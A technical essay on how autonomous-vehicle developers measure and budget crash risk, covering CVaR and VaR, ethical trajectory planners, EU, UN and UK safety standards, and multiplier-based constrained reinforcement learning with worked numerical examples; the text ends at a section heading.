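- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst fraction α of trips: $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)\,d\tau$.

Suppose manoeuvre X has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm of size 1, and manoeuvre Y has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm of size 100.

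| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of any harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| VaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose X causes harm 1 once in 1,000 attempts, and Y causes harm 100 once in 100,000, so their mean harm is equal. If the chance of any harm is limited to 1 in 10,000, X fails and Y passes. Y also has the lower value at risk (VaR) at that level. But X has the lower conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average harm over the worst 1 in 10,000 cases. In 100,000 attempts at Y, the worst ten include one with harm 100 and nine with no harm, for an average of 10, while the worst ten attempts at X average 1. If harm 1 is a bruise and harm 100 is a life-changing injury, the limit on the chance of harm rejects X for causing bruises but allows Y despite the risk of life-changing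 injury.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider limits on the probability of harm suitable for yes-or-no events but not for harms that vary in size. In their example, value at risk (VaR) rates a controller with a 20% chance of losing ten billion as less risky than one whose loss never exceeds 3, because VaR does not measure how large the losses are in the worst 20% of cases. They also reject the common practice of adding the variance to the mean loss, because it can favour a controller that does worse in one situation and no better in any other if its results vary less.

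VaR also depends on how a company divides up its driving. Suppose each of two cars has a 0.8 in 10,000 chance of causing harm of 100 on a given day, independently of the other. At the 1 in 10,000 level, each car has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one causes harm is about 1.6 in 10,000, so their joint VaR is 100. The joint CVaR can never exceed the sum of the cars' separate CVaRs. Majumdar and Pavone report that bank regulators on the Basel Committee moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

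CVaR does not always improve on the mean. It separates X from Y only if the designer chooses a fraction of worst outcomes smaller than 1 in 1,000. If the cost is 1 for any crash, and crashes are rarer than the chosen fraction, CVaR is the crash probability divided by that fraction, so it ranks policies exactly as the mean does. Estimating CVaR also requires evidence about very rare events. A company that simulates Y 100,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no harm, and would then estimate Y's CVaR as zero.

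Recalculating risk during a trip can also change whether a plan meets its limit. Suppose the average harm in the worst half of trips (the CVaR) must not exceed 3, and the car is equally likely to take a gravel road or a paved one. On the gravel road, every trip causes harm 3. On the paved road, a quarter of trips cause harm 6 and the rest cause none. Each road on its own has a CVaR of exactly 3, so the plan meets the limit once the car has turned onto either one. At departure, however, the worst half of all possible trips consists of the harmful quarter of the paved trips and three-quarters of the gravel trips. Their average harm is 3.75, so the plan breaks the limit.

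Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar reversal. To prevent it, they work backwards, assessing the risk of the last step and including the result in the assessment of the step before. They admit that this makes the final number harder to interpret. A limit on the mean also avoids the reversal, because if the average is at most 3 on each road, it is at most 3 overall.

### Four ways to pass a pedestrian

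Wongpiromsarn shows how much these choices matter with a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that someone steps into the road whatever the car does. In another 0.9% of cases, a pedestrian takes any slowing down as an invitation to cross, and in a further 1% only hard braking has that effect. Harm is the square of the speed at which the car hits someone. From these numbers, the mean and two versions of CVaR are:

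| Manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Mean | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Wongpiromsarn's method, every rule has its own risk measure and threshold. The rules are ranked, with avoiding pedestrians first, then keeping to the lane, then helping traffic flow and keeping passengers comfortable. Only risk above a rule's threshold counts against a manoeuvre, so all manoeuvres below it tie on that rule, and the choice between them depends on the lower-ranked rules.

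If the designer limits the chance of a collision to 0.1%, the car keeps going, because doing so meets the limit and breaks no other rule. Under a stricter limit, the car moves over if the designer tolerates a metre's deviation from the lane, and stops otherwise. If the designer instead limits CVaR over the worst 0.1% of cases to 200, and moving over still counts as a violation, the car slows down gently.

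CVaR over the worst 0.1% of cases favours the gentle slowdown over keeping going, which is an odd choice for a cautious designer. The slowdown causes ten times as many collisions and lowers the impact speed only from 15 to about 13 metres per second. It is favoured because both manoeuvres end in a collision in all of those worst cases, so only the impact speed matters. Over the worst 1%, keeping going looks far better. A designer who adopts CVaR to avoid rare catastrophes should therefore also look at the collision rate.

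The two manoeuvres with zero risk are safe only within the model, which has no following car or oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn mentions the real incident behind the example, in which a Tesla in Romania hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

### Whose risk the planner counts

All these measures need a figure for harm, and the same collision harms the people in it very differently. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate a separate risk for every road user. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car and predicts where everyone else might be at each moment. For each path and each road user $i$, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm and keeps the highest value over time:

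$$R_i=\max_t\;p_i(t)\,H_i(t)$$

The risk measure doesn't add up the risk from each moment, because the moments are not independent and the sum could count the same collision repeatedly. The drawback is that driving close beside a cyclist for five seconds scores no worse than doing so for one.

The harm $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the sudden change in speed that a person undergoes. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

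$$\Delta v_A=u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $u$ is the speed of one road user relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their paths. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a 90 kg cyclist who is crossing at 5, the cyclist's speed changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. Geisslinger and colleagues convert this into a probability of serious injury with curves fitted to US crash data, one for people in vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. They leave out age, gender and damage to property.

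The planner then combines four principles in a weighted sum:

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The average of everyone's risk |
| Equal treatment | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Protecting the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | A reduction in the weight on people who created the danger |

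Road users can be responsible for a collision because they broke a traffic rule or because they had room to avoid it. Motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous. Everyone's risk must keep some weight, and endangering a person at fault is never supposed to improve a plan's score. The printed formula doesn't guarantee this, because it divides total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the reductions for responsibility. In a crowded scene, the reduction for a careless pedestrian could exceed that pedestrian's share of the average risk. Dividing both terms by the number of road users fixes the problem.

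The principles can also conflict. Suppose one path exposes two people to risks of 1 and 5 in a million, and another exposes both to 5 in a million. The first has an average of 3 and a difference of 4, for a total of 7. The second has an average of 5 and no difference, for a total of 5. If total risk and equal treatment have the same weight and the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, the planner chooses the second path, which raises one person's risk fivefold without lowering the other's.

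Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the principles equally in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared their planner with one that considered only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner's were clearly lower for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and similar for the car. But the two planners caused similar harm to other road users in the accidents that occurred in the simulation. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

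Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report criticism that this planner takes some ethical principles out of context and combines principles that can conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues themselves object that it estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. A driver with the automated car in her blind spot has less information about its next move than the car has about hers, so the two face different risks from the same manoeuvre.

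Three planners were compared in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at a T-junction and the others involving merging or highway traffic. The egoistic planner minimised risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic planner minimised it from the perspectives of the other road users, and the collective planner minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to keep to their route and speed.

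Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the score of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The collective planner's total risk was equal to or lower than the egoistic planner's in every comparison, though these percentages alone don't show that because they have different starting points. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it exposed the car to considerable risk. At the T-junction, the collective planner covered about 1% less distance than the egoistic one, and the altruistic planner covered 2% to 11% less.

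The other vehicles again did not react. Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements. That uncertainty is part of the risk score, so a driver's score can improve because the car becomes easier to predict, even if injuries stay the same. Predictability is valuable, but a company that wants to limit injuries should measure it separately.

### Separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists

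A total, average or collective score can improve while one group does worse. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may refuse this exchange even though it saves 900 lives overall. According to an interview in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise had to shut down operations after its car dragged a pedestrian, even though the company claimed a large overall safety advantage based on its own data.

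One response is to give vulnerable people more weight. Wu and Lyu multiply the probability and severity of a collision by a vulnerability factor, which is higher for pedestrians than for people in enclosed vehicles. More occupants must then be saved to offset each pedestrian death, but the offset is still allowed. If a pedestrian's death counts four times as much as an occupant's, the 100 extra pedestrian deaths count as 400 occupant deaths, which the 1,000 occupants saved still outweigh.

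Separate limits do stop it. The company keeps one cost for each group $g$ and requires

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{c,g}^\pi]\le\beta_g\quad\text{for every group } g$$

A policy that exceeds the pedestrian limit fails, however many occupants it saves. According to Koopman and Widen, a European Commission expert group recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. The group also wanted automated cars to reduce existing inequalities in risk, which would require setting the pedestrian limit below today's level of risk. Goodall argues in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) that a person's exposure to risk should depend on vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. One reason to set a lower limit for cyclists than for passengers is that only the passengers chose to get into the car.

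Deciding where to stop dividing people into groups is difficult. Koopman and Widen's list of people onto whom risk might be shifted includes road workers, children, the elderly, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. Dividing people further leaves fewer crashes to count in each group, so the company needs more driving to show that it has stayed within each limit. Some of these limits should also stay out of the car's moment-to-moment decisions, since few people want a planner to compare pedestrians by age or skin colour. The company can instead check these limits using the fleet's injury records and correct the policy if one group is faring worse.

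## Setting the number: how much risk is acceptable

After a company decides which harms to count, it still has to choose a value for β. Engineering alone can't determine that value, because it sets how many people the cars are allowed to hurt. Regulators and safety engineers mostly argue from one of four standards: no worse than a human driver, fewer harms than without the cars, as low as reasonably practicable, and no unreasonable risk. The same car can meet some of these standards but not others.

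### Four standards applied to one car

In an invented example, a city's human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles. Drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers cover a tenth of those miles and have 21 injury crashes per million, while everyone else has 1. The company's automated car has 2.

Whether this car is "no worse than a human driver" depends on which driver it is compared with. It beats the average of 3, but it crashes twice as often as the careful majority. The city becomes safer when a drunk person takes this car home instead of driving, but a careful driver who switches to it takes on extra risk. The comparison also depends on the roads, because a car that keeps to the safest ones can beat the average without driving especially well.

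A positive risk balance means that fewer people get hurt with the automated cars on the road than without them. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing in 2017. The balance depends on which journeys the cars replace. If the company's car takes over a million miles of average driving, injury crashes fall from 3 to 2. But if cheap rides also add another million miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, the total is 4. The balance is then negative, even though the car is safer per mile than the average driver. No training method can fix that, because the extra miles depend on prices and on how many cars the company runs.

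British workplace-safety law developed the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an extra radar lowers the car's rate from 2 to 1.5 and costs $5 million a year for a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year. The radar prevents 50 injury crashes a year at $100,000 each, and a company under this standard would probably have to buy it. Under a fixed budget of 2 it wouldn't have to, because a budget gives no reason to reduce risk further once the car is within the limit. But the standard requires someone to judge what an avoided injury is worth, and the measures it requires can change whenever radars get cheaper. A company can combine the two by treating β as a ceiling and taking every reasonable step to stay well below it.

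Car engineers most often use the last standard, absence of unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as central to many leading safety methods, including ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and SOTIF, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. The standard accepts that some risk will remain but doesn't specify how much, so a manufacturer can claim that a car with a rate of 2 meets it, and a regulator who has the careful majority in mind can disagree.

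### What the law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The imaginary car would pass that test, because the definition doesn't require the human driver to be careful. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but it must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology, as far as this information is available.

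A footnote in the EU regulation gives an indicative limit for bringing an automated system to market of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change this figure.

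EU small-series rules let manufacturers register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year. If 1,500 cars each run 10 hours a day, they log about 5.5 million hours a year, and the risk limit permits roughly one death every two years.

Other numbers in the EU regulation describe conduct. If another vehicle cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid a collision as long as the time to collision is at least

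$$\frac{v}{2b}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the car is closing in, $b$ is its braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, $\rho$ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before it brakes, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The car must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, provided that the car is going no faster than 60. For a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle, it has to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, so a car that was travelling at 50 and hits the person at 30 has complied.

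An inspector can check these requirements on a test track in an afternoon. But they don't limit how many people get hurt, because that depends on how often drivers cut in with less than 1.64 seconds to spare and how often pedestrians step out from behind parked vans. A policy can influence both. One that drives fast past parked vans will meet the 20 km/h requirement and still injure more people than one that slows down before reaching them.

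For valet parking, the 2026 amendment requires the car to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path or crossing it. A limit of zero collisions is workable there because the car may not exceed 30 km/h and can nearly always stop.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but prescribe no fixed performance metrics (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The imaginary car with a rate of 2 would fail the human-driver standard if "careful" means the majority with a rate of 1.

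The draft also contained a much stricter requirement, that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This works better as a standard of conduct than as a rate. Under that standard, the policy may never choose a manoeuvre that a careful driver would recognise as the cause of a crash. Read as a rate, the requirement would set a budget of zero for collisions the car causes. But under the same draft, the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is below the threshold of unreasonableness, which would make no sense if no risk could remain.

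Neither text explains how to measure a careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed clarification treats the driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers could choose between several approaches, with none preferred over the others, but would have to explain how they apply the concept. One approach compares the car with a model of a reference driver. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, describe UN models of this kind for situations in which another vehicle cuts in, swerves out of the lane or brakes ahead. They point out that in all of these, everyone benefits if the automated car reacts well. The models don't help with the decisions a safety budget has to govern, in which one person's progress puts another person at risk.

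The two UN texts also differ in legal force. Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month, but Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for countries such as the US, Canada and China, which decide whether to adopt it. As of May, the US had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

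The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the four standards. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Act itself sets no crash rate. A car could meet the second aim without meeting the first. For example, a car with a rate of 2 that mostly replaced drunk drivers would make the roads safer but still be less safe than a careful driver.

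### How a developer decides

The law mostly leaves the number to manufacturers, so their own procedures matter a good deal. Waymo, the robotaxi company, conducts a readiness review before each new stage of testing or deployment. The 2020 document describes how the company then monitors whether the cars meet the metrics on which it based its approval, and acts on safety problems that emerge. Its stated philosophy is to reduce injuries and deaths by driving safely and to manage risk carefully as operations grow, but nobody outside the company could calculate β from that aim.

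Waymo's 2025 paper on approval guidelines, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, still treats the review as an assessment of the risk remaining in a new software release. It proposes criteria that other developers could use, whatever their technology.

Using several criteria helps because a single crash rate can hide a new fault that affects only cyclists, and it is known too late to stop a bad release. But the company chooses the measures by which it will judge itself, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Under the EU regulation, the approval authority tests the manufacturer's argument and spot-checks it. The manufacturer is still responsible for the system's safety, even when the authority accepts the remaining risk.

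### From a public target to a policy's budget

People usually state safety targets per mile or per hour, but a policy needs a budget for each trip. At an average of 30 mph, a limit of 1 injury crash per million miles is equivalent to 3 per 100,000 hours. Under that limit, the allowed chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is 5 in a million. If the trip includes 20 risky decisions, such as turning across traffic or passing a cyclist, the budget averages 2.5 in 10 million per decision.

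The target of 1 injury crash per million miles is only an illustration, but real benchmarks exist for deaths. The table uses the US and UK rates that Koopman and Widen gave in 2024, along with the EU's indicative limit.

| Target | Per hour at 30 mph | Per five-mile trip | Average per risky decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 injury crash per million miles (illustration) | 3 in 100,000 | 5 in 1 million | 2.5 in 10 million |
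| US drivers: 1 death per 74 million miles | 4.1 in 10 million | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 300 million |
| UK drivers: 1 death per 192 million miles | 1.6 in 10 million | 1 in 38 million | 1 in 770 million |
| EU limit: 1 death per 10 million hours | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 1.2 billion |

At 30 mph, the EU limit is about four times as strict as the US average and 1.6 times as strict as the UK average. These ratios change with speed because the EU limit is set per hour of driving. It allows one death per 600 million miles for a car that averages 60 mph, but one per 150 million miles for a car that averages 15 mph in a congested centre, which is laxer than the UK average. A company that operates in both settings should convert the limit separately for each, and check that the result is still lower than the death rate of human drivers on those streets.

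The injury target is harder to compare with the others because the comparison depends on the ratio of deaths to injury crashes. If one person dies for every 50 injury crashes, a car with 1 injury crash per million miles kills someone every 50 million miles, which is worse than the average US driver. If the ratio is one death for every 200 injury crashes, which is more plausible where traffic is slow, the same car kills someone every 200 million miles, slightly better than the average UK driver. A company that trains on injuries and reports deaths needs to know this ratio for its own routes.

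The last column shows an average, and a policy that accepted exactly that much risk at every decision would waste most of the budget. Suppose that on the five-mile trip, accepting a risk of $r_i$ in a million at decision $i$ saves $a_i\sqrt{r_i}$ seconds, so each additional bit of risk saves less time than the last. The value of $a_i$ is 1 for 18 routine decisions and 9 for two hard ones, a left turn across traffic and an overtaking manoeuvre. The trip's budget is 5 in a million.

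An even split gives each decision 0.25 and saves

$$\sqrt{0.25}\times(18\times1+2\times9)=18\text{ seconds}$$

The policy saves the most time when a little more risk would buy the same number of seconds at every decision, since otherwise it could gain by moving risk from one to another. With these curves, each decision should receive risk in proportion to $a_i^2$:

$$r_i=5\times\frac{a_i^2}{18\times1^2+2\times9^2}=\frac{a_i^2}{36}$$

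Each hard decision then gets 2.25 and each routine one about 0.03. For the same total risk, the car saves 30 seconds, two-thirds more than under the even split. But the people waiting at that left turn bear nine times as much risk.

### Keeping some of the budget for faults

All of this assumes that the policy may use the entire budget, but cars also crash for reasons unrelated to the policy's choices. A camera can fail, a software update can introduce a bug, or the car may not recognise a pedestrian in fog. The EU regulation distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards caused by systems that work as designed but not well enough, and its limit on overall risk covers both.

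The policy's budget is therefore what remains after subtracting an allowance for faults:

$$\beta_{\text{policy}}=\beta_{\text{total}}-\beta_{\text{faults}}$$

If faults cause 2 crashes per million trips, a target of 5 leaves 3 for the policy. In the example, this smaller budget reduces the time saved from 30 seconds to about 23. A company that forgot to allow for faults would train the policy to use all 5, and its cars would crash 7 times per million trips, 40% above the target. This mistake is easy to make because many simulators give the policy the exact position of every other road user. A policy trained in such a simulator can use the whole budget, leaving no room for crashes caused by sensor failures.

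The allowance for faults also depends on the driving policy. A car that follows closely or passes a cyclist with little room has less time to recover when its camera fails, so more faults lead to crashes under a bolder policy. The company has to estimate the allowance by simulating sensor failures while the finished policy is driving, then retrain the policy if the two parts together exceed the total. It should also keep some of the total in reserve in case the estimates are wrong, with the amount depending on how well it can check them.

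### A ceiling on every manoeuvre

Under the trip budget, the left turn carried 45% of all the risk. A company can prevent this kind of concentration by also limiting the risk of each manoeuvre. Geisslinger and colleagues include such a limit, the maximum acceptable risk $R_{\max}$, in their planner, which scores the risk to each road user.

The planner sorts the car's possible paths into four levels of validity and must choose from the highest level that contains any. A path whose risk exceeds $R_{\max}$ drops to a lower level, so the planner may take it only if the higher levels are empty. Among valid paths, the planner weighs risk against progress and comfort. If no valid path is left, as can happen in a sudden emergency, it still chooses a path, but based only on risk, until a valid one becomes available again.

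In the paper's example, a car is driving behind cyclists. Overtaking would exceed the risk ceiling $R_{\max}$ and staying behind wouldn't, so the car waits, however long it takes. Without the ceiling, saving enough time could have outweighed the risk of overtaking.

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts on automated driving about a similar scene. A passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist ahead is riding at half the car's speed, and a double yellow line forbids overtaking, although the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule. A planner with a risk ceiling could apply the same priorities, but someone would have to decide separately whether it may cross the line.

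Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the present safety level of human drivers as a first indication of the value of $R_{\max}$. But that level is an average over all driving. For a five-second path at 30 mph, the US death rate comes to about 6 in 10 billion. If that were the ceiling, the car could never make a left turn riskier than cruising along an empty road. The ceiling therefore has to be well above the average. A car could then stay just below it all day, so the ceiling no longer guarantees a safe trip, and a company needs the trip budget too.

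Adding a ceiling slows the car somewhat. In the example with 20 decisions, a limit of 1 in a million per decision cuts the risk of the two hard ones from 2.25 in a million each to 1. The other 18 can share the remaining 3 in a million. The car then saves about 25 seconds per trip, compared with 30 without the ceiling and 18 with an even split. Giving up five seconds seems reasonable when it more than halves the risk to the people at that junction.

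Some planners use a risk score that a company couldn't set directly to such a value. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning*, built a planner for weaving segments, where an on-ramp leads directly into an off-ramp and traffic constantly changes lanes. The planner surrounds other vehicles with a risk field that accounts for where they are heading, and uses a map of that field to restrict which paths it considers. They calibrated the field with aerial video of real traffic. In their test cases, the planner was safer than the human drivers, changed lanes faster and kept a steadier speed. But field strength isn't a probability of injury, so to hold such a planner to one death in 60 million trips, a company would have to run it with several limits on the field and measure the harm at each. Ma and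 colleagues make a related criticism of simpler measures such as time to collision, which they say depend on preset thresholds and react strongly to small changes in them.

### Objections to stating a number

Philip Koopman argues that a good fleet average shouldn't excuse reckless driving. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend herself by pointing to twenty years without a crash, and he thinks a computer driver should be judged no more leniently. He and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but rolls through stop signs. Such a fleet would meet almost any safety budget based on human crash rates.

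This is a convincing case against using an average alone. A ceiling on the risk of each manoeuvre solves part of the problem, because low risk on quiet roads can no longer offset pulling into one dangerous gap in traffic. But the ceiling doesn't stop the car from rolling through stop signs. If its sensors show an empty junction, the predicted risk is tiny, and the crash happens when they have missed somebody. That calls for a rule against rolling through stop signs, with its own limit on violations. The average is still needed, since a fleet can obey every rule and still hurt more people than human drivers do.

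A different objection is that people won't accept the same risks from a machine that they accept from human drivers. Geisslinger and colleagues expect that automated cars will need to be significantly safer than human drivers before the public widely accepts them. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people, asking some to judge risks from self-driving cars and others to judge risks from human drivers. For the same level of acceptance, the self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe.

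That is a reason to set a lower number, not to leave it unstated. Dividing the US death rate by four or five gives 0.8 to 1 death per 10 million hours at 30 mph, which is close to the EU's indicative limit. Dividing the UK rate the same way gives a number two to three times stricter than that limit. Survey answers are weak evidence for an exact factor, since people who reject a risk on a questionnaire may accept it when offered a cheap ride. Pedestrians don't get that choice, so their objection deserves more weight than a passenger's.

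A very strict risk limit also leads to more deaths if it keeps cars off the road that are already safer than the drivers they would replace. At the US rate, human drivers kill about 135 people over 10 billion miles. Cars twice as safe would kill about 68, but a regulator who insisted on cars five times as safe would forgo that reduction until the technology met that standard. Whether the regulator should wait depends partly on whether early deaths would turn the public against the technology altogether, and surveys about hypothetical risks can't settle that question.

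The third objection, likely to come from company lawyers, is that a document accepting one death in 60 million trips will look terrible in court after the first death. Research on mock juries suggests they have a point. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi asked nearly 500 jury-eligible people to judge companies whose products had hurt someone. They tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Companies that put a higher value on each life tended to face higher damages. The participants judged short written cases, so the effect may be smaller in a real trial, with expert witnesses and a jury that deliberates.

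A manufacturer can now hardly avoid stating how much risk it accepts. EU approval requires it to define acceptance criteria, and the UN rules require a written safety case. A record that compares the car with careful drivers, lists the improvements the manufacturer considered and explains why it rejected some of them will be easier to defend than one that only weighs money against lives.

A company that trains with a reward weight on crashes but writes down no limit has still accepted some level of harm. An expert witness could calculate from its code what crash rate is acceptable under the reward function, as Knox and colleagues did for published reward functions, and the company would then have to explain a number that nobody there had chosen.

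## Training a policy to keep one fixed budget

The usual way to train a policy to stay within a budget resembles the weighted reward. The policy still earns its reward minus a weight times its cost, but the training program adjusts the weight instead of a person choosing it. The program raises the weight when the measured cost is above the budget β and lowers it when the cost is below.

### How the multiplier method works

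Researchers call this self-adjusting weight the multiplier, λ. The program repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

1. It runs the current policy on a batch of simulated trips and records reward and cost separately.
2. It uses the records to update two estimates for each situation $s$ and manoeuvre $a$: the reward still to come, $Q_r(s,a)$, and the cost still to come, $Q_c(s,a)$.
3. It shifts the policy towards manoeuvres with a higher $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$.
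4. It compares the average cost per trip with β and updates λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{cost}-\beta)\bigr)$$

The step size η is a small positive number. λ rises when cost is above the budget, which makes the next policy drive more cautiously, and falls when cost is below it. Without the floor at zero, λ could turn negative after cost stayed below the budget for a long time, and training would then reward crashes.

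In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) recommend keeping the two estimates separate. Their method, SafeDQN, learns from stored records of past driving. If each recorded step had a single combined score, every change in λ would make all the stored scores out of date. Separate estimates also let an engineer inspect the risk estimate on its own. In a left-turn task, the risk estimate flagged 96% of the manoeuvres that led directly to a crash, and 97% of its warnings were right. In ordinary highway driving, only 21% of its warnings were right.

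λ works as a price for risk, in points of reward per unit of cost. The designer sets the limit, and training finds the price at which the car stays within it.

### Running the method with a budget of 4

Of the four policies in the two-way road example, waiting earns 60 points with 1 crash per million trips, taking only long gaps earns 64 with 4, overtaking readily earns 80 with 10, and staying parked earns 0 with 0. Suppose that β is 4, η is 0.1, and λ starts at 0, and that the program finds the best policy for each λ and measures its crash rate exactly.

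| Update | λ before | Best policy | Crashes per million trips | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Overtake readily | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Overtake readily | 10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Overtake readily | 10 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Overtake readily | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | Wait | 1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | Overtake readily | 10 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.7 | Wait | 1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.4 | Wait | 1 | 2.1 |

From here, updates 6 to 8 repeat forever. λ stays near 2.22, the weight at which waiting and overtaking tie. Overtaking raises λ by 0.6 and waiting lowers it by 0.3, so the car waits in two batches out of three. The cost over each cycle averages (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4.

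That isn't a coincidence. While λ stays above zero, every update adds η(cost − β) to it, so after $n$ updates

$$\text{average cost}-\beta=\frac{\lambda_n-\lambda_0}{\eta\,n}$$

λ never goes above 2.7 here, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training continues. After eight updates the average cost is still 6.6, because the car began with four batches of ready overtaking. After 1,000 updates it is within 0.03 of the budget.

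The company installs only one policy, however, and no policy in the cycle crashes exactly 4 times per million trips. A third of them crash 10 times, which is two and a half times the budget, and the company may install one of these if it keeps the last policy saved. A smaller η doesn't help. With η at 0.01, λ stays between 2.22 and 2.28, but the policy still switches between 1 crash and 10 per million trips.

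The company could keep both policies and pick one at random for each trip, which meets the budget on average but raises the objections to mixing discussed earlier. It could also test the saved policies and keep the best one within the budget. That would be the policy of waiting, which earns 6.7 points less than the mixture.

If the car must use one policy on every trip, a better option is to penalise only the part of a policy's average cost that exceeds the budget:

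$$\mathbb{E}[G_r^\pi]-k\,\max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb{E}[G_c^\pi]-\beta\bigr)$$

Waiting then scores 60, taking long gaps scores 64 and overtaking readily scores $80-6k$, so taking long gaps scores highest for any $k$ above 2.67. This penalty depends on a policy's average over many trips, so the program cannot subtract it from the reward when a crash happens.

A neural network usually changes more gradually than this example and may pass through policies in between. But λ reacts to cost already measured, so it can keep rising while the policy is still adjusting, and then overshoot. Schmidt and colleagues noticed that SafeDQN sometimes oscillated, but less so when both estimates assumed that the car would choose its next manoeuvre by the combined score.

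### What the price means

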